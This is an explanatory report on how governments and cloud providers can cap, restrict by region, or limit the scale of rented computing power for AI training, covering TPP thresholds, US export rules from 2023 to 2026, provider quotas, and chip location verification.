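# Capacity Caps, Region Restrictions and Workload Limits on Cloud Computing for AI Training

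## How AI developers rent computing power, and who can limit it

In cloud computing, customers rent computers in a provider's data centres and use them over a network. When the provider supplies only the machines and customers run their own software on them, this is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). AI developers use IaaS mainly for access to accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI arithmetic, such as the Nvidia H100. Most developers can't pay up front for a data centre with tens of thousands of accelerators, so many rent.

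A provider can limit what its customers do with these chips, by its own choice or because a government requires it. A capacity cap sets how much computing power a customer, a group of customers or a country may use. A region restriction depends on where the chips are, or on where the customer is located or headquartered. A workload-scale limit restricts the kind and size of the job, for instance by banning the training of any model that takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Researchers have proposed versions of all three, and US law now contains one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that rent out large amounts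 of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

### From request to running job

A company that wants to train a language model but owns no chips starts by opening an account with a cloud provider. The provider asks for a name, a billing address and a means of payment, and later sees the network addresses from which the company's staff log in. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, list these among the data that providers already collect, and warn that customers can falsify much of it. The provider can apply a region restriction at this stage by refusing a customer because of where it, or its parent company, has its headquarters. How well that works depends on know-your-customer (KYC) checks of who the customer is, who owns it and for whom it acts.

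The account comes with a quota, which limits how many machines of each type the customer may run at once. Providers set quotas for ordinary commercial reasons, such as scarce chips and unpaid bills, but a quota can also serve as a capacity cap. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment submitted to BIS, Heim and Egan (2023) wrote that customers who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, and that providers often designed a cluster for a particular customer. Chips were scarce in 2023, and the threshold may well have changed since. Still, when a customer places an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the provider has an obvious opportunity to ask questions and write a cap into the contract.

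Next the customer picks a region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. A nearby data centre responds faster, and data-protection law may determine the choice. Region restrictions can apply a second time here, because the provider can decline to offer its best chips in certain places. A customer may be blocked by one restriction but not the other. In the mid-2020s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, but could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. A restriction based only on the location of the chips would not have stopped those companies.

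Scheduling software then assigns physical machines to the customer, who can rent them on demand, billed by the second or the hour, or reserve them for days or months. A capacity cap takes effect most directly at this step, because the software assigns no machines beyond the limit. Large AI customers generally don't share their accelerators with other customers. Some rent "bare metal" machines and run all the software on them themselves, so the provider sees less of what happens inside each machine, though it still controls the network.

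The accelerators in a large training run constantly exchange intermediate results, so the customer needs thousands of them on fast connections. The same number of chips scattered over several sites is a poor substitute. The size of the connected group is therefore the earliest point at which a provider can limit the scale of a workload. If the provider connects only small groups of machines at high speed, a very large training run is impractical, whatever the customer intends.

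Once the job is running, the provider records which chips the customer holds and for how many hours, for billing. Many providers also log power draw and network traffic to keep the machines working properly. A provider can use these records to check total use over time against a cap and to look for signs of a training run above the permitted size. Heim and colleagues note that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use. The order of the steps will differ somewhat from firm to firm.

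### Training, inference and the size of a run

Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. Inference is running a trained model to produce those outputs, such as answers to users' questions. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model using a smaller set of data, counts as training because it also changes parameters, though it usually takes far less computation than the original training.

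In a large training run, all the chips work on one model and must keep sharing their updates. For inference, the developer can run many separate copies of the model, each on a small group of chips, and can place the copies in different data centres. Heim and Egan point out that inference for a large number of users may take more computing power in total than training. A large bill is therefore weak evidence of a large training run. The same chips could have been used for one large run, several small ones or a busy chatbot, and a capacity cap applies equally to all of these.

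The size of a run is a product of four numbers:

**size of run = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time**

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOPs it can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that peak a real job achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

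Heim and Egan give the example of 48,000 H100s running for 60 days (5.184 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak of about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so together they would perform about 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 10²⁶. At $5 per chip per hour, renting them would cost nearly $350 million. Heim and Egan chose 10²⁶ because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used it as the threshold for reporting training runs to the government.

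A second published estimate matches the formula less closely. Heim and colleagues suggest that reaching the same threshold would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. By the formula, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 chips would have been enough. The difference does not affect their argument, but a legislator who used such an estimate to cap the number of chips would have set the cap more than 50% too high.

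A provider's billing records supply the number of chips, their type and the hours of use for the formula, but not the utilisation. Assuming 100% utilisation gives an upper limit, so the cluster in Heim and Egan's example could have done at most about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its 60 days. For a closer figure, the provider has to measure utilisation, for example with the counters inside accelerators that track the operations they perform. Even an exact total is only an upper limit on the size of any single run, since the customer may have divided the computation among several jobs.

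US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Many chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones has the same TPP either way. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall into the most tightly controlled category, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

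Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100s (dividing by 15,832, the TPP of one H100, gives 758). TPP measures speed, regardless of how long or how heavily the chips are used. A cap on aggregate TPP therefore restricts how fast a customer can compute, but the customer's total computation keeps growing for as long as the rental lasts. Restricting that total, whatever the speed, would require a limit in FLOP.

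### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues defend asking cloud providers to police developers' use of computing power, even though a government could deal with the developers directly. They compare providers to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments. One provider serves many developers and can already see which few use enough computing power to matter. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can take on four roles.

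As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft, with guards and locks at the data centre and controls on its machines and network. Theft can undermine limits on training, because a thief who copies a finished model doesn't need the training run that a limit was meant to prevent. Heim and colleagues think current measures are adequate against opportunists when the customer also does its part, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

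Record keeping requires little that is new, because providers already need most of the records for billing. As a verifier, the provider also checks whether the customer is who it claims to be, how much computing power it has used and whether a job looks like training or inference. Heim and colleagues think all of this is probably feasible for large jobs. They do not think a provider can currently confirm finer details, such as which data went into a model, without inspecting the customer's code or data, and they consider such inspection unacceptable.

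Cloud providers can enforce limits because they control the machines. They routinely close accounts, and they can also stop a single job, slow it down or reduce the number of chips until the customer shows that it has the right approval. They cannot yet block one particular model while the rest of the account keeps running, because they do not look inside the customer's software.

The evidence behind these judgements is fairly thin. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read published privacy policies. They describe the result as a conceptual model, well short of a plan ready for use. The interviews support the claim that the data exist, but give much less support to the claim that providers could catch a customer who tries to mislead them. Heim and colleagues list detecting such customers among the open problems.

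### Renting compared with selling

Governments first tried to control AI computing power through chip sales. Heim and Egan compare selling chips with renting out computing power on four points. An exporter can choose the country a chip first goes to but has no direct control over where it goes next, while a cloud provider that checks its customers properly can refuse a country for as long as the service lasts. The seller of a chip knows the first buyer, whereas a provider can verify its user repeatedly. A seller cannot see what the chip is doing, but a provider can at least see how much computing power a project uses. Finally, a provider can end rented access, while a government that changes its mind about an exported chip cannot turn it off.

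Because the United States could cut off rented access at any time, they saw no need in 2023 for a general ban on Chinese customers. They recommended checking the largest users, refusing service to specific blacklisted companies, and waiting for evidence that the models had become dangerous. They feared that a blanket ban would push customers towards providers in less regulated countries, where the United States could not monitor them at all.

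A provider can cut off a customer's cloud access, while a seller can't easily recall a chip, but the cutoff stops only future computation. In Heim and Egan's example, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run lasts 60 days. If the provider or the government takes longer than that to notice and decide, the customer already has its model, and a copied model is no easier to recall than a sold chip. Leaving access open until there is a reason to cut it off therefore requires quick detection, and in 2023 no one had shown that providers could deliver it.

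The law has also changed since then. BIS used to advise that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. The rule can also apply to chips that have already left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre starts to use such chips for restricted customers, the party responsible needs a new authorisation. Heim and Egan's table did not account for this legal control over chips already sold. However, the government does not physically control the chips, so the requirement has little effect unless someone finds out that their use has changed.

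### Who the limits are for

People who propose these limits have two purposes. The first is to deny computing power to foreign rivals. The stated aim of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies similar reasoning to rented chips, to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. Limits with this purpose depend on who the customer is, so a Chinese company may be forbidden to do work that an American company may do on the same machines.

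The second purpose is to control dangerous development by anyone, including domestic companies. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues discuss limits of this kind in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, including a speculative scheme in which several parties would have to agree before a very risky training run could start. For this purpose, the job matters more than the customer's nationality, so workload-scale limits are the natural tool. However, they suit only dangers that take a great deal of computing power to create. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, yet it needed fewer than 10²³ operations. A limit low enough to catch a harmful model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

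Rental limits alone do little for either purpose, because some of the largest developers rent little or no computing power. Meta, for example, runs its data centres mainly for its own use, and Google is both a cloud provider and a developer. Limits on rental contracts do not apply to a company that trains models on its own chips. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such companies anyway, so that none can escape them by calling its use internal. But the four roles assume that a provider has some independence from its customer, and a company that supplies itself has an incentive to be lenient with itself. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protection, supervision like that applied to banks, or direct inspection by the regulator.

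## Capping how much computing power a customer can use

Anyone who writes a capacity cap has to decide what to count, and two caps that look equally strict can allow very different amounts of training if they count different things. A government could limit the computing power a customer has in use at one moment, the chips it receives in a year, the hours of use it accumulates, or its share of a larger total.

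### Four designs

A cap on computing power in use limits how many chips a customer can run at once. A customer at the limit can't start another machine until it gives one back, but it can keep running the machines it has for as long as it pays. The 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule is this type of cap.

A cap on deliveries limits how many chips a buyer receives in a year. It suits sellers, who see what they ship but not how the buyer uses it. But the buyer's stock keeps growing. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, each customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to National Law Review (2026). A customer who received the full allowance would have had about 1,700 H100s after one year and 5,100 after three, if the old chips kept working.

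Under a cap on accumulated use, the provider adds up a customer's chip-hours (one chip running for one hour is one chip-hour) and stops the customer when the total reaches the limit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of that size needs about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A customer could reach that total with 758 chips over 386 days or 29,000 chips over ten days, but the ten-day run would leave the provider very little time to notice that something is wrong.

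A cap on a share limits one party to a fraction of what another party gets. The United States does this for chips sold to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to export chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 to China. It now decides case by case. To qualify, an exporter must show, among other things, that exports of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

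The introduction to the rule in the Federal Register (2026) describes this as a limit on shipments, while the binding text compares aggregate TPP. The two are equivalent for a single model of chip, since every unit has the same TPP. The US total counts all shipments from the day the chip first went to American commercial customers until the exporter applies for the licence. If American customers had received a million H200s by then, exporters could send 500,000 to China, with an aggregate TPP of about 7.9 billion, or about 660 times the 12 million threshold.

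A share cap can therefore allow sales of a very large number of chips. BIS designed the conditions to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and for that purpose the ratio matters more than the amount. But the rule's ratio is rough because it compares sales of the same chip only. It leaves out the faster chips that American customers can buy and Chinese customers can't, as well as the chips that China makes for itself. The US total also never falls, so if American buyers move to a newer chip, exporters can keep selling the old one to China until they reach half the number American customers ever received.

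BIS can at least count these chips as they leave the United States. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that the relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made abroad must enter the country before going to China. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before a shipment leaves. The exporter supplies the sales figures, and BIS has said it will routinely check them. The 50% limit does not restrict how many of the chips any one company in China uses.

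### Chips, TPP, megawatts and chip-hours

A cap needs a unit, and every unit in use becomes less accurate as chips improve. A chip count is the easiest to understand and check, but it goes out of date fastest. A cap of 758 chips allows 12 million TPP if they are H100s and about 41 million if they are Nvidia's newer B300s. A regulator who set the cap in chips would have to revise it for each new model.

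TPP makes that adjustment automatically. National Law Review estimates that a customer reaches 12 million TPP with 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. However, TPP measures only arithmetic. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its faster memory lets it serve many models to users more quickly. Under the January 2026 export rule, a chip therefore qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and it exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its memory. Under a cap on aggregate TPP alone, customers will get more from the same allowance as memory and connections improve.

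TPP can also overstate how much a new chip helps with training. The B300's TPP is 54,000, 50% higher than the B200's, but the gain appears to come from 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for inference. If the B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16 bits, 223 B300s perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second, a third fewer than 758 H100s with the same aggregate TPP.

Electrical power, measured in megawatts, is useful because an inspector can estimate it from outside the building. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If an H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,000 of them. The 758 H100s that make up 12 million TPP would need little more than one megawatt. Megawatts are a reasonable way to find large sites but a poor way to limit a single customer. A fixed limit in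 megawatts also becomes looser over time, as chip makers keep increasing computation per watt, and it counts power used by ordinary web servers the same as power used for AI.

A cap in chip-hours accounts for time but, like a cap on the number of chips, doesn't account for differences in chip performance. At 16-bit precision, a B200 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per hour as an H100. A provider can correct for this by multiplying each chip's hours by its TPP, but an idle chip would still use up the allowance as quickly as a busy one. A cap in FLOP would solve both problems if the provider can measure utilisation reliably.

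### How cloud providers enforce quotas

Cloud providers already enforce capacity caps for commercial reasons. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives each account a default quota in each region. According to the AWS manual section *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a request to start a rented machine fails if it would put the customer over the quota. The customer can then shut something down or ask for a higher quota.

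The default quota for AI chips can be zero. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a quota of 0 for new accounts for the P family of machines, which carry Nvidia's data-centre accelerators. Defaults in other regions may differ. To request more, a customer fills in an online form with the region, the type of machine and the new limit. According to AWS's *How do I increase the service quota of my Amazon EC2 resources?*, the company reviews all such requests and requires a separate one for each region.

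Google Cloud sets two kinds of quota on accelerators for each project, a workspace in which a customer keeps its machines. One applies to each model of chip in each region, and the other, a global quota, covers all models in all regions together. A customer with quota left in one region still can't start a machine there if the project has used up its global quota. For some of the most powerful chips, including the H200 and the B200, Google has no standard quota and offers quotas only to customers who commit to a contract or who accept machines that Google can take back at short notice.

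In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes wanting a single accelerator for 50 to 100 hours a month to fine-tune a Korean speech model. The project's global quota was 0, and Google's system automatically rejected a request to raise it. When the user tried to start a machine, it failed with a message that the global limit was zero. This is one person's account and Google's reasons are unknown, but it suggests that a provider can automatically enforce a cap down to a single chip.

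A government that wanted to build on these quotas would have to change some of them. AWS automatically raises its on-demand quotas as a customer's use grows, and Google may do the same. That suits quotas meant to prevent accidents and unpaid bills, but a legal cap would have to stay fixed. AWS also counts its on-demand quotas in virtual processors, the general-purpose processors that run alongside the accelerators. Two machines with the same number of virtual processors may differ greatly in how much AI work they can do, so the provider would have to convert the quota into TPP or a similar unit.

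The provider would also have to add up everything a customer rents, including machines rented under different arrangements. Besides on-demand machines, AWS sells Capacity Blocks, which are groups of accelerator machines that a customer reserves for fixed dates. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* gives a limit of 256 machines on any one date across all of an organisation's accounts. These machines do not count towards the on-demand quota, so a customer can rent them in addition to the on-demand machines its quota allows.

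AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks expands to new regions* (2024) reports that 64 P5 machines contain 512 accelerators. At that ratio, 256 machines would contain 2,048. If all of these are H100s, their aggregate TPP is about 32 million, or 2.7 times the 12 million threshold. Each block holds at most 64 machines, so a single training run on all 2,048 chips would depend on the connections between blocks.

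The length of a reservation also matters, as the history of Capacity Blocks shows. In 2024, a customer could reserve a block for at most 28 days, in which 2,048 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* now gives a maximum of 182 days, in which the same number of machines could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times as much.

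### What 12 million TPP allows

Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence above 12 million TPP. Suppose a cloud provider applied that figure as a flat cap on one customer. Dividing it by 16 gives a peak of 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the customer would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough to complete a training run of about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days (7.776 million seconds).

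If the customer trains with 8-bit arithmetic, the same TPP allows twice as many operations:

| | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at peak | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Operations per second at 40% utilisation | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total in 90 days | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 386 days | 193 days |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |
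| Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 53 years | 26 years |

The last row corresponds to Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training the model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 8-bit column is probably optimistic, because developers usually keep some steps of training at higher precision and may not reach the same utilisation. Even so, a legislator who set a cap with 16-bit training in mind could be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

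A customer under this cap could not come close to repeating the largest training runs of 2025 in any useful time. But it could train AlphaFold 2, the protein model that needed fewer than 10²³ operations, in less than four days. It could also fine-tune a large model that someone else had trained and published, do any number of smaller training runs one after another, or use the chips for inference.

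The cap limits how fast a customer can compute but not for how long, so it doesn't limit the total computation in a single training run unless someone also specifies the run's maximum length. It affects the capabilities of the resulting models only indirectly.

### Long runs, better algorithms and several sites

A customer with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer. At 12 million TPP, it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year, or in about six months with 8-bit arithmetic. Developers have good reasons to avoid runs of many years, since hardware fails and a model that takes five years to train will be out of date before it is finished. Longer training is therefore a serious weakness of a cap meant to keep customers below 10²⁵ FLOP, but a small one if the limit is 5 × 10²⁶.

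The obvious remedy is to also limit accumulated use. A provider could, for instance, combine the 12 million TPP cap with an allowance of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year. At 40% utilisation, the customer could run all its chips for 193 days before the allowance ran out. If the provider could not measure utilisation and assumed 100% to be safe, it would stop the same customer after 77 days, and an honest customer would lose 60% of its allowance.

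Under a yearly allowance, a developer could put two years' computing power into one model, because developers routinely save partly trained models and continue training them later. A limit on each model would prevent this, but the provider would have to know which jobs belonged to which model. A yearly allowance would also restrict inference, because a company that runs a chatbot around the clock would use it up without training anything.

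Better algorithms are harder to deal with. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. The rate is uncertain, but the effect is large for any plausible value. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, then three years after the cap takes effect, a 90-day run of 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP can produce a model that would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

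The 53 years in the table fall even further. A customer that wanted a model as capable as Grok 4 would do best to wait about five years, until the necessary computation had fallen to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and then train for a year and a half, finishing in less than seven years. If the necessary computation halved only every two years, the best plan would take a little over eleven years. These figures assume that the customer can obtain the better algorithms and that these algorithms work as well on a few hundred chips as on many thousands. Neither is certain, because leading developers keep many of their methods secret.

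As algorithms improve, a cap meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach only delays it. A cap meant to keep a rival behind can still succeed even when the rival's models improve, because better algorithms also help developers who have no cap.

A government can lower the cap periodically in response. If the computation needed halves every year, the cap must also halve to give the same protection. It would fall from 12 million TPP to 1.5 million after three years, which is about 95 H100s or 28 B300s. After five years it would be 375,000 TPP, or 24 H100s. By then the cap would affect small companies and university laboratories, and customers with existing contracts would have to give up chips they had paid to reserve. Lowering the cap can probably keep it effective for a few years, but not indefinitely.

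A customer may also use several data centres. If the cap applies to each site separately, a customer with ten sites can use 120 million TPP. At 40% utilisation, the ten sites would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 386 days, while a single site would need more than ten years. A real run would lose some of this speed because chips in different places exchange data more slowly, but the loss is smaller if each site works on its own for longer and sends updates less often. At 20% utilisation, the ten sites would still finish in a little over two years.

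According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule applies its threshold to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. A digital link is enough, so the sites do not need a dedicated cable between them. This is the right approach in principle, because ten sites that train one model count as one. But almost all data centres are connected to the internet, so whether sites are counted together depends on whether they share work. Establishing that requires knowing what the customer is running at each site.

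Counting by customer, wherever the chips are, is simpler. AWS already does this for Capacity Blocks, with a limit that covers all of an organisation's accounts. Google's global quota covers every region but only one project, so a customer with several projects has several quotas. AWS's on-demand quotas are separate for each region, so a customer with approval in five regions has five quotas. A provider can use its own records to add up a customer's use across projects and regions, but if the customer rents from several providers, each sees only its own part of the total.

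## Restricting where computing power is rented and by whom

Governments rarely want to cap everyone. Most limits so far are aimed at customers connected with a particular country, and a rule can define that connection in three ways: by where the chips are, by where the user connects from, or by where the customer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters. "Chinese access to AI chips" can mean any of these, and the answers often differ. Here is how a restriction aimed at China would treat five customers:

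| Customer | Chips in China? | Connects from China? | Headquarters in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer whose engineers in Hangzhou use chips in Malaysia | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same developer, with its engineers in Singapore | No | No | Yes |
| An American company whose engineers in Shanghai use chips in Virginia | No | Yes | No |
| Volvo Cars, majority-owned by Geely of Hangzhou, using chips in Sweden from Sweden | No | No | Yes |
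| A Singaporean company using chips in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese client | No | No | No |

A restriction on the location of chips affects none of these customers. The headquarters test covers the Chinese developer wherever its engineers work, but it also covers a Swedish car maker. None of the tests covers the Singaporean company unless the provider also asks whom the company is acting for.

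### What the provider knows

A cloud provider knows where its chips are. The customer chooses a region, but the provider's software assigns the machines, so the customer can't falsify where the machines are. A government mostly has to rely on what the provider tells it.

The location of chips is a poor indicator of who benefits from them, and restricting a region affects everyone who wants to rent there, including local universities and hospitals.

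To find out where a user connects from, the provider looks up the user's network address in a database that matches blocks of addresses to countries. The address shows where the traffic enters the internet, which may be far from the person. Many companies send all their staff's traffic through one office, and ordinary privacy services reroute traffic in a similar way. A location test also wrongly includes an American engineer on a business trip to Shanghai and misses a Chinese company's branch in Singapore.

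Network addresses are especially weak evidence of who is behind a training run. A chatbot has many users, whose locations form a pattern, but a handful of engineers can start and supervise a large training run from almost anywhere. A provider has good reason to ask questions if a customer who claims to be Malaysian always logs in from Beijing, but it learns very little if the customer always logs in from Kuala Lumpur.

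To apply the headquarters test, the provider can use the contract, payment records and company registers. A bank transfer is better evidence than a name typed into a form because banks have to identify their account holders, but the transfer identifies only the company that pays. If a Singaporean subsidiary pays from a Singaporean account, the provider has to trace the chain of owners, perhaps through several countries, to find the ultimate parent.

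Checking where a customer is headquartered is easy for Alibaba or ByteDance, whose headquarters are public knowledge, and much harder for a small company founded last year. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese AI companies are exploring access to American and European data centres through local entities without obvious ties to China. The industry insiders it cites consider these arrangements risky and doubt they can supply clusters large enough to train new models. If they are right, the headquarters test works best for the customers who matter most, because a company that needs tens of thousands of chips is hard to disguise.

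### Verifying where a chip is

A provider's knowledge of its own chips doesn't help if the provider is lying, or if someone has moved the chips out of the building. Researchers have proposed that chips prove their location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

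No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go both ways, a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds comes from a chip at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. It can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, a round trip of more than 13 milliseconds for light.

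A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested, so an honest operator with a poor connection could fail the check. The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. It shows only where the chip is, not who is using it, so a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, passes equally well whether its user is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer.

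The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location. In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Because the software is optional, it can help operators who want to show that they obey the law, but smugglers won't install it.

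Verification in late 2026 still relied largely on records. National Law Review explains that, under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers. Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An inspector could compare the two figures, since chips moved elsewhere would no longer draw power at the data centre.

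### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (90 Fed. Reg. 4544, 15 January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious attempt to combine limits on location with limits on quantity. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and eased this requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries.

The top tier contained 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier contained Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, which could receive almost no chips. About 120 countries fell in between, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The rule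 capped the number of chips that these countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Singapore, could receive.

A buyer could obtain chips by five routes:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Allied exemption | Companies located in an allied country, with headquarters there, in another allied country or in the US | None |
| Low-volume allowance | Any customer in a capped country, unless its headquarters or parent was in a barred one | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year (about 1,700 H100s) |
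| National allocation | Other customers in a capped country, with a licence | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 (about 50,000 H100s) |
| National approval | Approved data-centre operators with headquarters outside the barred countries | About 5.1 billion TPP per company in each country by the end of 2027 (about 320,000 H100s) |
| Universal approval | Approved operators with headquarters in the US or an allied country | At least 75% of their controlled chips in the US and allied countries, and at most 7% in any one other country |

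Everyone in the country who used that route shared the national allocation. Low-volume purchases and purchases by approved operators didn't count towards it, so a country could receive far more than 50,000 H100s if the buyers accepted BIS's security conditions. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, each kind of approval had its own access and security conditions.

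Suppose an operator with universal approval had a million H100s, measured by TPP. It had to keep at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 70,000 (7%) in any one country outside that group, such as Malaysia. It therefore needed at least four countries to place the remaining 250,000 outside the group, because three could hold only 210,000. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States.

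These percentages cap a share, so they have the same weakness as the 50% limit on chips sold to China. An operator that added 100,000 chips in Virginia could add another 7,000 in Malaysia. The rule set no total limit on computing power outside the allied countries, but it tied growth there to growth at home, so most of an approved operator's chips would stay where the United States or a close ally could inspect them.

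The caps depended on where chips were located, while the routes a company could use depended on where it was headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in France, for example, could not use the allied exemption. Neither test dealt directly with a Chinese customer who rented chips from a Malaysian operator, so the rule relied partly on a new control on model weights, the files that contain a model's parameters. The control covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese developer who trained such a model on American chips in Malaysia would have needed a licence to transfer its weights to China.

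This control on model weights had a large gap because it did not cover published weights, which anyone can download. ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии* describes Alibaba's Qwen as an open-source model that developers outside China use widely.

Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS objected that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. The caps therefore never had a measurable effect, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded them.

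### How Chinese developers rented abroad

The headquarters test already applied to chip purchases. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, according to National Law Review. The rule did not expressly cover companies that only rented computing power, so renting abroad appeared to be legal.

In May 2025, according to Mondaq, BIS warned suppliers that training AI models for Chinese companies in any data centre was a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses. A red flag requires the supplier to look more closely but doesn't forbid the business, and ordinary commercial training continued.

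Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* summarises a November 2025 Financial Times report that relied on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the arrangements. According to the report, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest language models in Singapore, Malaysia and other countries. They leased capacity from non-Chinese companies that owned and ran the data centres. The sources described a steady shift abroad from April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

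DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and could train in China. The other companies also kept some work there. ServerNews, citing the same report, adds that Chinese companies increasingly used domestic chips for inference. They also had to fine-tune models for Chinese clients within China, because Chinese law keeps personal data in the country. The work most likely to go abroad was large training runs, which the export controls were mainly meant to prevent.

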